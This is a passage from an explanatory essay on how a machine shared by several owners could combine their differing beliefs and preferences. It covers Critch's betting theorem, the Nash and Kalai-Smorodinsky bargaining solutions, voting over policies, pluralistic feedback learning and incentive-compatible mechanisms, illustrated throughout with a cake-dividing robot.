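Allowing the parties to be vague about their beliefs doesn't help much. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets each party consider many probabilities, some more plausible than others, and lets the group leave some options unranked. If the parties' tastes differ enough, a group that respects every unanimous preference must still ignore somebody unless they all find one set of probabilities most plausible. For example, if Alice found 50% the most plausible probability of red and Bob found 51%, the group would have to ignore one of them even though they nearly agree.

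### Agreements that sharing information would overturn

People whose probabilities match can also agree for bad reasons. In one form of this, which economists call complementary ignorance, each party doesn't know something that the other knows. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the restricted Pareto condition can then require a group to adopt a preference that all its members would drop if they pooled their private information.

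Suppose Alice and Bob hold the two cards from the earlier example, hers black and his white, and a cake stall is open only if the cards match. Each gives the stall a 50% chance of being open. At those odds, sending the robot to buy a cake for them to share equally is worth 10 to each of them, and staying at home with some biscuits is worth 8. Both prefer the stall and they agree on the probability, so the restricted Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it too. The trip also passes the no-betting test. But if they showed each other their cards, they would know that the stall is shut.

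*Bayesian social aggregation* also notes that a planner who knows the parties' beliefs well enough to apply the condition already knows enough to pool their information. Alice gives zero probability to every state in which her card is white, so her beliefs reveal the card. The parties should therefore exchange what they have seen before anyone applies either test.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, found spurious agreement among people with the same vague beliefs. In their example, a reform gives one politician, Ann, a utility of 30 in the first of two states and −70 in the second, and gives another politician, Bob, the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. Both consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for the first state. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because for each of them some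 plausible probability gives the reform an expected utility of 10. Yet their average utility under the reform is −20 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if tastes differ enough, a group that refuses to make such a judgment whenever all its members refuse must ignore somebody's tastes, unless everyone has the same single probability. So if neither owner of a machine will rule out a risky plan, the machine's designer shouldn't count that as support for the plan.

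Agreeing on a voting rule instead of a policy may not spare the owners all this, because the choice of rule can itself be a bet. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives the example of a vote on an amendment that needs a two-thirds majority. Supporters and opponents all accept the two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters share its view. Nakada and colleagues suggest, as a minimum standard for such rules, that at least one voter should get the result they want more than half the time, whatever the true pattern of opinion. If every pattern of opinion is possible, the only rules that meet this standard are weighted majority votes that never end in a tie.

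### The case for allowing the bet

The best reason to allow bets is that the parties may otherwise refuse to share a machine. Critch told Filan that he values Pareto optimality mainly because it makes cooperation more likely. Negotiators don't know exactly how good one another's fallbacks are. If a plan could be better for one party without being worse for the other, leaving it unchanged raises the risk that someone will reject it.

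Suppose Alice and Bob could each send their own robot to race for the cake. The robots' struggle would spoil part of it, so the winner would get a utility of 25 and the loser 0. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each values the race at 22.5. Both will therefore reject halving the cake, which each values at 20, but accept the colour policy, which each values at 27. Their fallback, the race, is a bet much like the duel, and it is more wasteful than the colour policy because their utilities total 25 instead of 30.

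Switching from the race to the colour policy passes the no-betting test. If the race and the colour were both even chances, the race would be worth 12.5 to each person and the colour policy 15. Two countries that each expect to win an arms race are in a similar position. If they are forbidden to bet through a shared machine, they could be left with the arms race itself, which is a far more destructive bet.

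Another reason is that overruling the parties' beliefs requires someone to say whose beliefs are right. In Blume and colleagues' market model, when two traders disagree, an allocation that gives each of them something can't be efficient by both their own beliefs and the true probabilities, whatever those are. A planner who knew the true probabilities could correct the allocation, but Blume and colleagues see no reason to think planners know them better than traders do.

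The right correction also depends on the true probability of red. Halving serves both Alice and Bob better than the colour policy only if that probability is between one third and two thirds. If Alice's 90% is right, banning the bet leaves her 7 worse off and Bob 17 better off in expectation, so a government as confident as Alice wouldn't see the ban as neutral.

### Critch's own view

Critch doesn't recommend following his theorem. He told Filan that it describes what efficient policies do, and that he sees it partly as a negative result because a lot of bad outcomes can follow from it. As an example, he imagined agreeing to record their interview with software that he assumed would respect his privacy, while Filan knew that it wouldn't. Critch would have cooperated because of his mistake, and would then have been harmed by it. A shared machine would settle another bet like this at every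 step.

Filan pointed out that stock markets also reward people with better information, and that most people seem to tolerate this. Critch, a former trader, agreed that such rewards encourage people to predict well. But he worried that a small minority could afford the best predictions, profit from them, and end up controlling most resources. He took the Occupy Wall Street protests as evidence that not everyone accepts this.

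When Filan asked how the research might do harm, Critch imagined someone simply running the formula. People would agree to terms that looked excellent by their own beliefs, and those whose beliefs were wrong would end up "really screwed over". He thought this was unlikely, though perhaps the most likely way for the idea to do serious damage. He said he had no theorem for balancing fairness against getting everyone to join. He wanted the institutions that control powerful AI systems to share information with one another, perhaps with a small payment to those that knew more at the start.

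### Four ways to write the policy

The parties could allow full betting, set a minimum weight for each party, plan with one agreed prior, or limit the size of the bet. The table shows what each option does when Alice and Bob start with equal weights.

| Option | What the robot does | What each expects beforehand | What Alice and Bob get on red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full betting | Gives red cakes to Alice and green ones to Bob | 27 | 30 and 0 |
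| Floor below one third | The same as full betting | 27 | 30 and 0 |
| Floor above one third | Always halves | 20 | 20 and 20 |
| One agreed prior, fixed equal weights | Always halves | 20 | 20 and 20 |
| Betting a quarter of the time | Uses the colour policy with probability 25%, otherwise halves | 21.75 | 22.5 and 15 on average |

With a floor, the machine shifts weight between the parties as in Critch's theorem, but never lets a party's share fall below a set level. For a single cake, the floor either changes nothing or removes the bet, because the machine gives one party the whole cake only when that party's share of the weight is above two thirds.

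A low floor matters more over a long run of cakes. Suppose the floor is 5% and a series of red cakes has pushed Bob's weight down to it. Two green cakes in a row raise his weight to 81%, and the robot gives him the second green cake. Without a floor, if there had been ten more red cakes than green, he would need ten green ones in a row to get back to equal weights. But a floor on weights doesn't guarantee him any cake while his weight is at the floor. For that, he has to negotiate a floor on what he receives.

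With one agreed prior and fixed equal weights, the robot halves the cake whatever probability Alice and Bob settle on, so each of them, by their own beliefs, expects 7 less utility than from the bet. The robot will also use the agreed probabilities in decisions that involve no bet, so each party must accept some plans it considers mistaken. For groups of three or more, Brandl derives one way to choose the prior and the weights from a set of conditions that include treating everyone alike. The group averages everyone's probabilities, rescales each utility function to run from 0 to 1, and adds the rescaled utilities.

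A machine with an averaged prior can still learn whose forecasts are better. In a thought experiment from Yang's *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024), one expert gives a 90% chance to no disease outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while a second is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. If each expert updates on the news and a planner then averages their opinions, mild and severe each get 50%. If the planner averages their original opinions and then updates by Bayes' rule, severe gets 91%, because the first expert had thought an outbreak unlikely. In a shared machine that averages first, the better forecaster would gain influence over the machine's beliefs, but their wishes would get no extra weight.

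The last option takes its idea from *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, which studies restrictions on trade such as borrowing limits and transaction costs. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, Blume and colleagues look for restrictions that would improve on free trade across a wide range of them. They use three standards: whether everyone gains, whether the worst-off person gains, and whether a weighted sum of utilities rises. Halving beats the colour policy by the first standard only if the true probability of red is between one third and two thirds. It wins by the second, and by the third with equal weights, whatever that probability is. The worse-off person can expect at most 15 from the colour policy and gets 20 from halving, while the total is 30 under the colour policy and 40 under halving.

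These results support halving as the default, with only enough betting to keep both parties from leaving. If they would otherwise race, which each values at 22.5, betting a quarter of the time isn't enough. The robot would have to use the colour policy at least 36% of the time, and at 36% whoever lost the bet would average 12.8.

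## Choosing one policy from the efficient ones

Suppose Alice and Bob share one probability of red, because they pooled their evidence or agreed on a prior for the robot to use. Betting on the colour no longer appeals to both of them, but they still have many efficient policies to choose from. Always giving Bob the whole cake is worth 0 to Alice and 30 to Bob, written (0, 30). Always halving it is worth (20, 20), and always giving it to Alice is worth (30, 0). The robot can also draw lots between halving and one of the other two policies, which gives every point on the straight lines from (20, 20) to (0, 30) and to (30, 0).

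### What each party has without an agreement

Suppose nobody gets any cake if they can't agree, but Alice has a pie at home worth 15 to her. Her fallback is 15 and Bob's is 0. She will refuse any policy she values below 15, which rules out giving Bob the whole cake more than a quarter of the time. The remaining efficient policies run from (15, 22.5) through (20, 20) to (30, 0).

Bargaining can succeed only if some feasible outcome gives every party at least as much as its fallback. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states this condition for any number of parties. Alice and Bob would not meet it if their fallback were the race for the cake, which each valued at 22.5. Once they share a belief about the colour, no policy gives both of them more than 20, so to reach an agreement they would also have to become less confident about the race.

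Giving every party a veto is a simple way to protect fallbacks. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had the model GPT-4.1 play the representatives of three groups in games where their interests conflicted. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at one group's expense. Only two passed when unanimity was required, and both benefited everyone. A veto lets a party block an agreement that would leave it worse off, but it doesn't determine which of the acceptable policies to propose.

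### The Nash solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed four properties that a rule for choosing an outcome ought to have.

1. Pareto optimality: the outcome is efficient.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the parties would leave the feasible outcomes and fallbacks unchanged, both get the same.
3. Scale invariance: a change in the units or the zero point of one party's utility makes no difference to the outcome.
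4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the rule didn't choose makes no difference either.

Nash proved that only one rule has all four. It picks the policy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks $d^1$ and $d^2$:

$$(\mathbb{E}[U^1;\pi]-d^1)\,(\mathbb{E}[U^2;\pi]-d^2)$$

among policies that give each party at least its fallback. The proof requires a convex set of feasible outcomes, which the robot's ability to draw lots provides.

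On the line from (20, 20) to (30, 0), Bob loses two units for each unit Alice gains. If she gets $x$, he gets $60-2x$, and the product is $(x-15)(60-2x)$. This is greatest at $x=22.5$, so the Nash solution is (22.5, 15). The robot gives Alice the whole cake with probability 1/4 and halves it with probability 3/4. Although Alice never eats the pie, it gets her 2.5 more than she would from always halving the cake, and leaves Bob with 5 less.

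Another argument for this rule doesn't start from axioms. According to *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), earlier work showed that rational parties who take turns making offers converge on the outcome this rule selects. But the paper also notes that human negotiators tend to settle well below the efficient frontier, and that models trained on their dialogues learn to do the same.

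### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky (1975) kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced the fourth with individual monotonicity. Suppose the options change so that Bob could get at least as much as before for every level of utility that Alice might demand, while her best possible outcome stays the same. Then Bob mustn't end up with less. For two parties, as *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) sets out, the only rule that satisfies the new list gives both of them the same fraction of the largest gain each could hope for:

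$$\frac{u^1-d^1}{u^1_{\max}-d^1}=\frac{u^2-d^2}{u^2_{\max}-d^2}$$

where $u^j$ is what party $j$ gets and $u^j_{\max}$ is the most it could get while the other still accepts.

Alice could get at most 30, a gain of 15. Bob could get at most 22.5, because beyond that Alice prefers her pie. Giving each of them four sevenths of their maximum gain leads to about (23.6, 12.9), and the robot gives Alice the whole cake about 36% of the time. This result depends on how the maximum is defined. If Bob's maximum were set at 30, ignoring Alice's fallback, the formula would give (22.5, 15), which happens to be the Nash solution.

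The two rules can respond differently when an option is removed. Suppose the robot can no longer give Bob the whole cake, an option neither rule would have chosen. The Nash solution stays the same, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (24, 12) because the most Bob can get falls to 20. Bob therefore has a reason to insist on keeping an option that nobody intends to use.

Suppose instead that the robot learns one new cut, two thirds for Alice and one third for Bob, worth 25 to her and 14 to him. Before, he could get only 10 when she got 25. Yet the Nash solution moves to (25, 14), so his payoff falls from 15 to 14. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (24.6, 14.4), and both people gain. This is a good argument for Kalai-Smorodinsky if the parties expect to upgrade their machine and bargain again each time, because a party that expects to lose from an upgrade may try to block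 it.

That argument is weaker for larger groups. The usual extension maximises the smallest fraction any party gets, and *Beyond Predictions* (2025) applies it to lending decisions that affect a bank, an applicant and a regulator. But *Maximin Relative Improvement* notes that with more than two parties, several outcomes may tie for best, and some may be inefficient.

Neither rule requires the parties to share beliefs, because each can calculate its expected utility from its own beliefs. If Alice and Bob again assigned red probabilities of 90% and 10%, with the same fallbacks, the Nash solution would be the colour policy, worth 27 to each. So choosing a bargaining rule doesn't settle whether the policy may bet.

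### When the weights don't determine the policy

Critch's theorem describes an efficient policy by its starting weights, so Alice and Bob might hope to write down a pair of weights and let the robot do the rest. For the Nash solution this doesn't work. The only weights that allow it are 2/3 for Alice and 1/3 for Bob, and with those weights every policy on the line from (20, 20) to (30, 0) has the same score:

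$$\tfrac23\cdot20+\tfrac13\cdot20\;=\;\tfrac23\cdot22.5+\tfrac13\cdot15\;=\;\tfrac23\cdot30+\tfrac13\cdot0\;=\;20$$

If her weight is slightly lower, the robot always halves the cake, and if it is slightly higher, she always gets the whole cake. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lies on the same line and has the same problem.

Critch lists this tie as an open problem and adds that some of the tied policies may leave a party worse off than their fallback would. For example, with the weights reversed, giving Bob every cake scores as well as halving them, but Alice would prefer her fallback, the pie.

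Critch proposes fixing this by changing the parties' utilities very slightly, so that the frontier curves and each point on it has its own weights. He leaves the form of the change to later work. The change has to depend on the probabilities in the policy. If it only gave each outcome a new number, a lottery would still be worth the average of its outcomes and the edges would stay straight. For example, if the robot gives Alice the whole cake with probability $p$ and halves it otherwise, it could subtract $0.1p^2$ from her expected utility. With a weight of about 66.78% for her, the best policy then has $p=1/4$, and the adjustment is less than 0.01. But the whole edge now corresponds to weights between 66.67% and 67.11%, so the planner has to be very accurate.

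Writing the lottery into the agreement is simpler. Two parties never need more than two policies and one probability. But if the robot draws the policy at the start, the loser may then want to withdraw.

A machine can also run the lottery one step at a time. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) does this for a language model that writes a joint statement for people who disagree. The method first finds the lottery over finished statements that maximises the product of the people's expected utilities. The model then writes one piece of text at a time, choosing each continuation in proportion to the total probability of the finished statements it could still lead to. This produces each statement with exactly the probability the lottery gave it.

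The parties also have to decide whether to judge fairness before or after the draw. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) compares applying a welfare function to average results with applying it to each run and then averaging. The Nash solution applies it to average results. If the robot instead calculated the product for each actual division, giving Alice the whole cake would score $15\times0=0$ and halving would score $5\times20=100$, so it would always halve. The paper recommends judging each run when a single run matters most, and judging averages when the machine will repeat the task. With a new cake every day, the robot wouldn't need a random draw, because it could give Alice every fourth cake and halve the rest.

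### Why the scale of a utility function matters

If Alice's utilities were three times as large (90 for a whole cake, 60 for half and 45 for the pie), a robot that adds her utility to Bob's would give her the whole cake, for a total of 90, instead of halving it for a total of 80. The Nash product would triple for every policy, so the same policy would still maximize it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky fractions would not change.

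A machine may have to learn utilities from behaviour, which doesn't reveal their scale, so designers who want to add utilities must impose one. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as weights on criteria, rescales the weights and averages them across stakeholders. In one version the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, and in another the weights themselves do. A person who cares about only one criterion gives it a weight of 1 in both versions. A person who cares equally about two gives each about 0.71 in the first version and 0.5 in the second. The first version therefore gives the second person more influence, though neither version is obviously fairer.

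Ignoring scale has a drawback too. If Alice really were three times as hungry as Bob, a weighted sum could reflect that and the Nash solution couldn't. That is acceptable for two firms negotiating a contract, but harder to defend if the machine allocates medical care.

### Threats

So far the fallbacks have been fixed, but a party may be able to change them. Suppose Bob can credibly threaten to ruin part of Alice's pie if they don't agree. Carrying out the threat would lower her fallback by 5 and, because of the trouble involved, his by 4, so the fallbacks become 10 and −4. The Nash solution moves from (22.5, 15) to (21, 18), and Bob gains 3 without having to carry out the threat. On this edge, Bob gains from a threat as long as carrying it out would lower his fallback by less than twice the amount it would lower hers.

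Nash extended his theory in 1953 to cover threats. The parties first commit to threats, and the product formula then uses the threatened outcome as the fallback. For two parties who can pay each other, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai later proposed the coco value, which accounts for threats in a similar way. It splits the largest total the parties could earn together equally, then moves half of the lead that the stronger party could secure, if each tried only to finish ahead of the other, from the weaker party to the stronger.

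These rules predict the results of hard bargaining as much as they offer advice. Two states bargaining over a shared AI system would each get better terms by worsening the other's fallback, which is what it gets if talks fail. For example, each might build weapons that neither wants to use. A rule that measures fallbacks on the day of signing may therefore encourage the arms race that the shared system was meant to replace. The states could instead use the fallbacks as they stood before talks began. Neither would then have a reason to build up threats during the talks, though each could still exaggerate its fallback.

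### Voting over policies

Pairwise bargaining doesn't extend easily to a machine with hundreds of owners. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) instead lets the parties vote over policies, so nobody has to compare utility scales. In principle each person could rank every deterministic policy, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

Policies can be ranked using the occupancy measure, a list of how often a policy takes each action in each state. A person's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by the person's reward for that action in that state. The possible lists form a convex shape with flat sides, like the polygon of utilities but usually with many more dimensions. A policy's rank for a person is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of lists that give that person a lower expected reward.

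For one cake, all the lotteries over the three divisions form a triangle. Alice and Bob each prefer halving the cake to two thirds of these lotteries. With fallbacks of 15 and 0, Alice prefers the Nash solution to 81% of the lotteries, but Bob prefers it to only 37.5%.

Alamdari and colleagues adapt several rules to these ranks:

- The max-quantile rule makes the lowest rank that anyone gives the chosen policy as high as possible. They prove that some policy always ranks above at least $1/e$, or about 37%, of the volume for everyone, however many people there are. No higher figure holds in every case.
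- The Borda rule maximises the sum of everyone's ranks.
- The proportional veto core lets any fraction of the people block the same fraction of policies. To find a policy in it, each of $n$ people in turn strikes out the share $1/n$ that they like least.
- Approval voting picks the policy that the most people place above some threshold. This is computationally hard when the threshold is above 7/8.

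They tested the rules, except for the veto core, on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. The simulated owners cared about different warehouses, and the scale of their penalties for an incident varied at random. With five owners who each cared about one warehouse, maximising the sum of rewards almost ignored one of them and gave a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximising the lowest reward gave 0.29, Borda 0.023 and max-quantile 0.019. But the random scales put the sum of rewards at a disadvantage, and the comparison didn't include maximising the Nash product, which would have been a stronger baseline.

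The volumes also depend on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the robot can give Bob the whole cake with its left hand or its right, and the designer counts these as two actions. More of the volume now consists of policies that favour Bob, so halving the cake is better than 89% of policies, by volume, for Alice but only 44% for Bob. To even this out, the max-quantile rule gives Bob the whole cake about 27% of the time. Alice then expects 14.7, less than her pie is worth. The rule allows this because it doesn't take fallbacks into account.

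Alamdari and colleagues let the reward functions reflect "subjective beliefs", but assume everyone agrees on how actions change the world. If Alice and Bob disagreed about that, the same policy would have a different occupancy measure for each, and they would no longer be voting over the same set of measures. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) similarly assumes one common model of the world, in which an agent maximises the sum of payoffs to principals who discount the future at different rates.

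### Learning from several parties' feedback

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. LaCroix complained that pooling everyone's comparisons hides their disagreements, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling also applies an unstated rule for combining the comparisons.

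Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with three responses. Half of the people value A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 1/2 and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly for every pair, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. If the developer records which party made each comparison, it can learn a reward function for each party and combine them with a welfare function. The sum of rewards is 1 for all three responses, but the product and the minimum are both highest for B.

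Their method estimates all the parties' reward functions together, on the assumption that these depend on a few shared features of the responses. It then judges each policy by the worst rewards that are still plausible given the data, so that it doesn't choose a policy because of a lucky estimate. With high probability, the error in each party's estimated rewards is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\left(r^2+\frac{d\,r^2\log d}{M}+\log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

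where $n$ is the number of comparisons per party, $M$ the number of parties, $d$ the number of features, $r$ the number of combinations of features that matter, and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. The middle term shrinks as $M$ grows because the parties share the work of finding which combinations matter.

Comparisons show only differences between rewards, so adding a constant to all of a party's rewards would leave the data unchanged. Zhong and colleagues fix the constant by assumption and acknowledge that another choice could lead to a different policy. Suppose one policy is worth 9 and 1 to two parties and another is worth 4 to each. The products are 9 and 16, so the second policy wins. Adding 10 to every value changes the products to 209 and 196, so the first wins. The zero point therefore serves as a fallback that the parties have not negotiated.

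Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, set the constant so that a known base policy has the same average score on every objective. If that score is zero, the base policy acts as everyone's fallback. They mainly aim to reduce the computation needed, by turning a welfare function that isn't a plain sum into a series of weighted sums, which existing methods can handle. Each group can set a minimum standard, and the method looks for a policy that comes as close as possible to meeting all of them. But the groups all agree on how well each response does on each objective, such as safety or helpfulness, and differ only in how they combine the objectives.

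*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a newer successor, addresses the earlier decision of whose feedback to pay for. It uses a welfare function to divide a limited budget for human comparisons among simulated types of user. This helps because even a fair rule will serve a party badly if the machine has learned little about what that party wants.

Zhong and colleagues assume the parties give honest feedback, though *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that one strategic party can ruin the result. They also use one distribution of prompts for everyone and don't record the parties' beliefs separately from their preferences. If Alice prefers a response because she thinks it is true, her belief becomes part of her reward function, and later evidence that she was wrong won't change her priority.

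### Comparing the rules

The table applies each rule to the cake example, assuming shared beliefs and fallbacks of 15 and 0. The first four rules could also use expected utilities that each party calculates from its own beliefs, but the other three, as originally designed, could not.

| Rule | Alice and Bob get | What it needs to know | What it guarantees | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
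| Weighted sum (equal weights) | 20, 20 | Weights, and utilities on a common scale | Efficiency, if every weight is above zero | Depends on scale, ignores fallbacks, and can leave a whole edge tied |
| Nash | 22.5, 15 | Fallbacks, and utilities on any scale | Efficiency, and at least the fallback for everyone | Rewards threats, and new options for a party can hurt it |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 23.6, 12.9 | As for Nash, plus the best each party could get | For two parties, efficiency and an equal fraction of the possible gain | Rewards threats, depends on options nobody would use, and can be inefficient for larger groups |
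| Highest utility for the worst-off | 20, 20 | Utilities with a common scale and zero point | The highest possible minimum | Depends on scale, ignores fallbacks, and may sacrifice large gains for a tiny one |
| Max-quantile | 20, 20 | Each party's ranking of policies, and one model of the world | A rank above at least 37% of policies for everyone | Ignores fallbacks and depends on how the designer lists actions |
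| Borda over policies | 20, 20 | As for max-quantile | The highest total rank | Sets no minimum for any one party, and has no known fast exact method |
| Nash product learned from feedback | 20, 20 | Comparisons labelled by party, and a zero point for rewards | Nearly the best product, given enough honest and varied comparisons | Treats an arbitrary zero point as the fallback |

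## Getting honest reports of beliefs, observations and interests

Every calculation so far used the parties' true beliefs, utilities and fallbacks. Critch's 2017 model assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs, so neither could lie about them unnoticed. A real machine has only what the parties tell it and what it can infer from their behaviour, and a party can often get a better policy by misleading it.

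### When a false belief pays

Suppose Alice thinks red has a 75% chance and Bob thinks it has a 40% chance. The robot gives them equal starting weights and computes the efficient policy from whatever they report. If both are honest, seeing red raises Alice's share of the weight to 65%, just short of the two thirds she needs to get the whole cake. If she claims 85%, seeing red raises her share to 68%, and she gets the whole cake. The table shows the result of each claim if Bob is honest, with values based on their true beliefs.

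| Alice's claim for red | If red | If green | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | All to Bob | Half each | 5 | 24 |
| 20% to 70% | Half each | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| 70% to 80% (the truth is 75%) | Half each | All to Bob | 15 | 26 |
| Above 80% | All to Alice | All to Bob | 22.5 | 18 |

Alice gains most by exaggerating, but even pretending to agree with Bob would serve her better than the truth.

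Bob can lie too. If he expects Alice to claim 85%, he can claim 50% and again get half of a red cake or all of a green one. Alice then does best with a claim such as 60%, which makes the robot halve every cake. Neither can now gain by changing their claim, and each expects 20. Both could do slightly better if the robot knew their true beliefs. It could then follow the policy from the table's last row 68% of the time and the honest policy otherwise, which is worth 20.1 to Alice and about 20.6 to Bob.

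### Procedures that make honesty the best choice

A procedure is incentive compatible if no party gains by misreporting. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, use a fairly weak version, in which honesty has to be best on average for each party if the others are honest. Write $x^j$ for what party $j$ privately knows, $\hat{x}^j$ for anything else it might report, and $\pi(\cdot)$ for the policy that the procedure picks. The condition is

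$$\mathbb{E}\big[U^j;\pi(x^j,x^{-j})\,\big|\,x^j\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[U^j;\pi(\hat{x}^j,x^{-j})\,\big|\,x^j\big]$$

where $x^{-j}$ is what the other parties know. A stronger version requires honesty to be best whatever the others report.

According to the revelation principle, any outcome that strategic parties reach in any bargaining game can also be reached by a procedure in which they report the truth. The designer asks each party in confidence for its private information, works out what that party would have done in the original game, and does it on the party's behalf. If a party could gain by lying to this procedure, it could also have gained by playing the original game differently, so it wasn't playing its best strategy there. The designer therefore only has to examine procedures in which parties report truthfully, because haggling, voting and sealed offers can't achieve anything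 that those procedures can't.

The principle guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium of the new procedure, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing course alone. There may be others. *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information* (Palfrey and Srivastava, 1989) gives an example in which one person always makes the same report because they are indifferent, which leaves the other person worse off. The paper shows how to remove such equilibria by adding options to the procedure, provided there are at least three people and each person's utility depends only on the outcome and their own information. The method therefore doesn't cover Alice and Bob, who are only two people. Evidence is also harder to elicit than tastes, because the method works much less generally when one party's evidence bears on what another party should want.

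People may also fail to reason their way to an equilibrium, particularly in a game that nobody has played before. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015), traders think only one or two steps ahead. Some bargain less aggressively than the theory predicts, and for them an ordinary auction in which people shade their offers does better than any honest procedure. The principle as stated here also assumes that everyone reports to the same procedure. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) studies several parties who contract separately with one supplier who holds the secret, and shows how each party's best menu of offers depends on its rivals' menus.

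### What private fallbacks cost

Alice's pie, worth 15 to her, gave her a fallback she could exaggerate. With true fallbacks of 15 and 0, the Nash solution is worth 22.5 to her and 15 to Bob. If she says the pie is worth 25, the formula gives her 27.5 and him 5. But if Bob has biscuits worth 8 to him that he hasn't mentioned, he will refuse, and they will eat the pie and the biscuits, although both would rather have halved the cake.

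Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that losses like this are unavoidable in a simple trade. A seller owns one object that a buyer might want. Each knows their own value for the object but has only probabilities for the other's, and the two ranges of possible values overlap. If both can refuse to take part and nobody outside supplies money, no procedure can transfer the object in exactly those cases where the buyer values it more.

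Suppose it is Alice's turn to have the robot on Saturday, and Bob would like to buy the day from her. Each thinks the day is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the other. If they always traded when they should, a Bob who values the day at \$60 would get it 60% of the time. A Bob who values it at \$61 could claim \$60, get the day just as often and pay the same, and he would come out 60 cents ahead of the first Bob on average. To keep him honest, the procedure has to leave him at least that much better off. Adding up these steps from zero, a buyer with value $v$, measured in hundreds of dollars, must expect a gain of at least

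$$\int_0^v t\,dt=\frac{v^2}{2}$$

which averages 1/6, or \$16.67, over all the values he might have. By the same reasoning, Alice's gain must also average at least \$16.67. But the average gain from perfect trading is only \$16.67 in total, so somebody else would have to contribute the missing \$16.67.

Without a subsidy, they do best by trading only when Bob values the day at least \$25 more than Alice does, which gives an average gain of 9/64 of \$100, or \$14.06. A game that Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied achieves this. Alice and Bob each name a price at the same time, and if Bob's is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices. In equilibrium, Alice asks for more than the day is worth to her, and Bob offers less than it is worth to him. If it is worth \$30 to Alice and \$50 to Bob, she asks for \$45 and he offers \$41.67, so they miss a trade that would have gained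 them \$20.

A fixed price does nearly as well. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, calculate that a price of 1/2 (\$50 here), which either side may refuse, yields an average gain of 1/8, or \$12.50. Each side does best by being honest, whatever the other does. They also prove that when both values come from the same distribution, a price equal to its mean always secures at least half of the possible gains. For a couple sharing a robot, that simplicity is surely worth the \$1.56 it gives up. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's calculation, a profit-making broker would earn most by allowing only trades in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least \$50, which would reduce the average gain to \$8.33.

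The theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, each with equal probability, then the rule "sell at 2 if both agree" produces a sale exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) shows that efficient trade is also possible for some people whose utility isn't linear in money. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) examines when it is possible with two assets.

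The right to refuse also matters. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier work had found honest and efficient procedures that need no subsidy, but some people who already know their own values expect to lose under them. Alice and Bob could both expect to gain from such a procedure before they know what any particular Saturday will be worth to them. This is another reason to write the shared policy early. Two states that already know how well they could manage alone may fail to agree on a joint system that would have been better for both.

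### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, shows that almost no voting procedure the robot could use without chance would make honesty best for each player whatever anyone else reports. He proves that if such a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and gives every player a best strategy regardless of what the others do, for any utilities the players might have, then it has a dictator. Vlek's *Allan Gibbard* defines a dictator as a player who can secure any of the outcomes by choosing the right strategy.

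The cake has three possible divisions, so the theorem applies. Adding up reported utilities, maximising the Nash product and voting by Borda all depend on more than one person's report, so each rewards lying in some situation. The theorem doesn't establish how often such situations arise.

Drawing lots doesn't help much. Gibbard showed in 1978 that if a procedure uses chance and gives no one a reason to lie, it must be a lottery over two kinds of simpler procedure, in which either one person chooses from a menu or only two outcomes are possible. Alice and Bob could toss a coin and let the winner divide the cake. Neither would have a reason to lie, but both would do worse than if they halved it. If the procedure must also be Pareto optimal ex ante, it has to be a dictatorship.

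Designers can avoid the theorem by ruling out some preferences. Suppose everyone has a favourite division and likes others less the further they are from it. The robot can then ask Alice and Bob for one proposal each, add a fixed proposal to halve the cake, and pick the middle one of the three. Neither of them can bring the result closer to their favourite by lying. The robot can also remove the incentive to lie by charging each person for the loss that their report causes others. However, neither method may suit robots that learn by watching people, because people's preferences over long sequences of actions can have several separate peaks, and household robots don't usually charge their owners.

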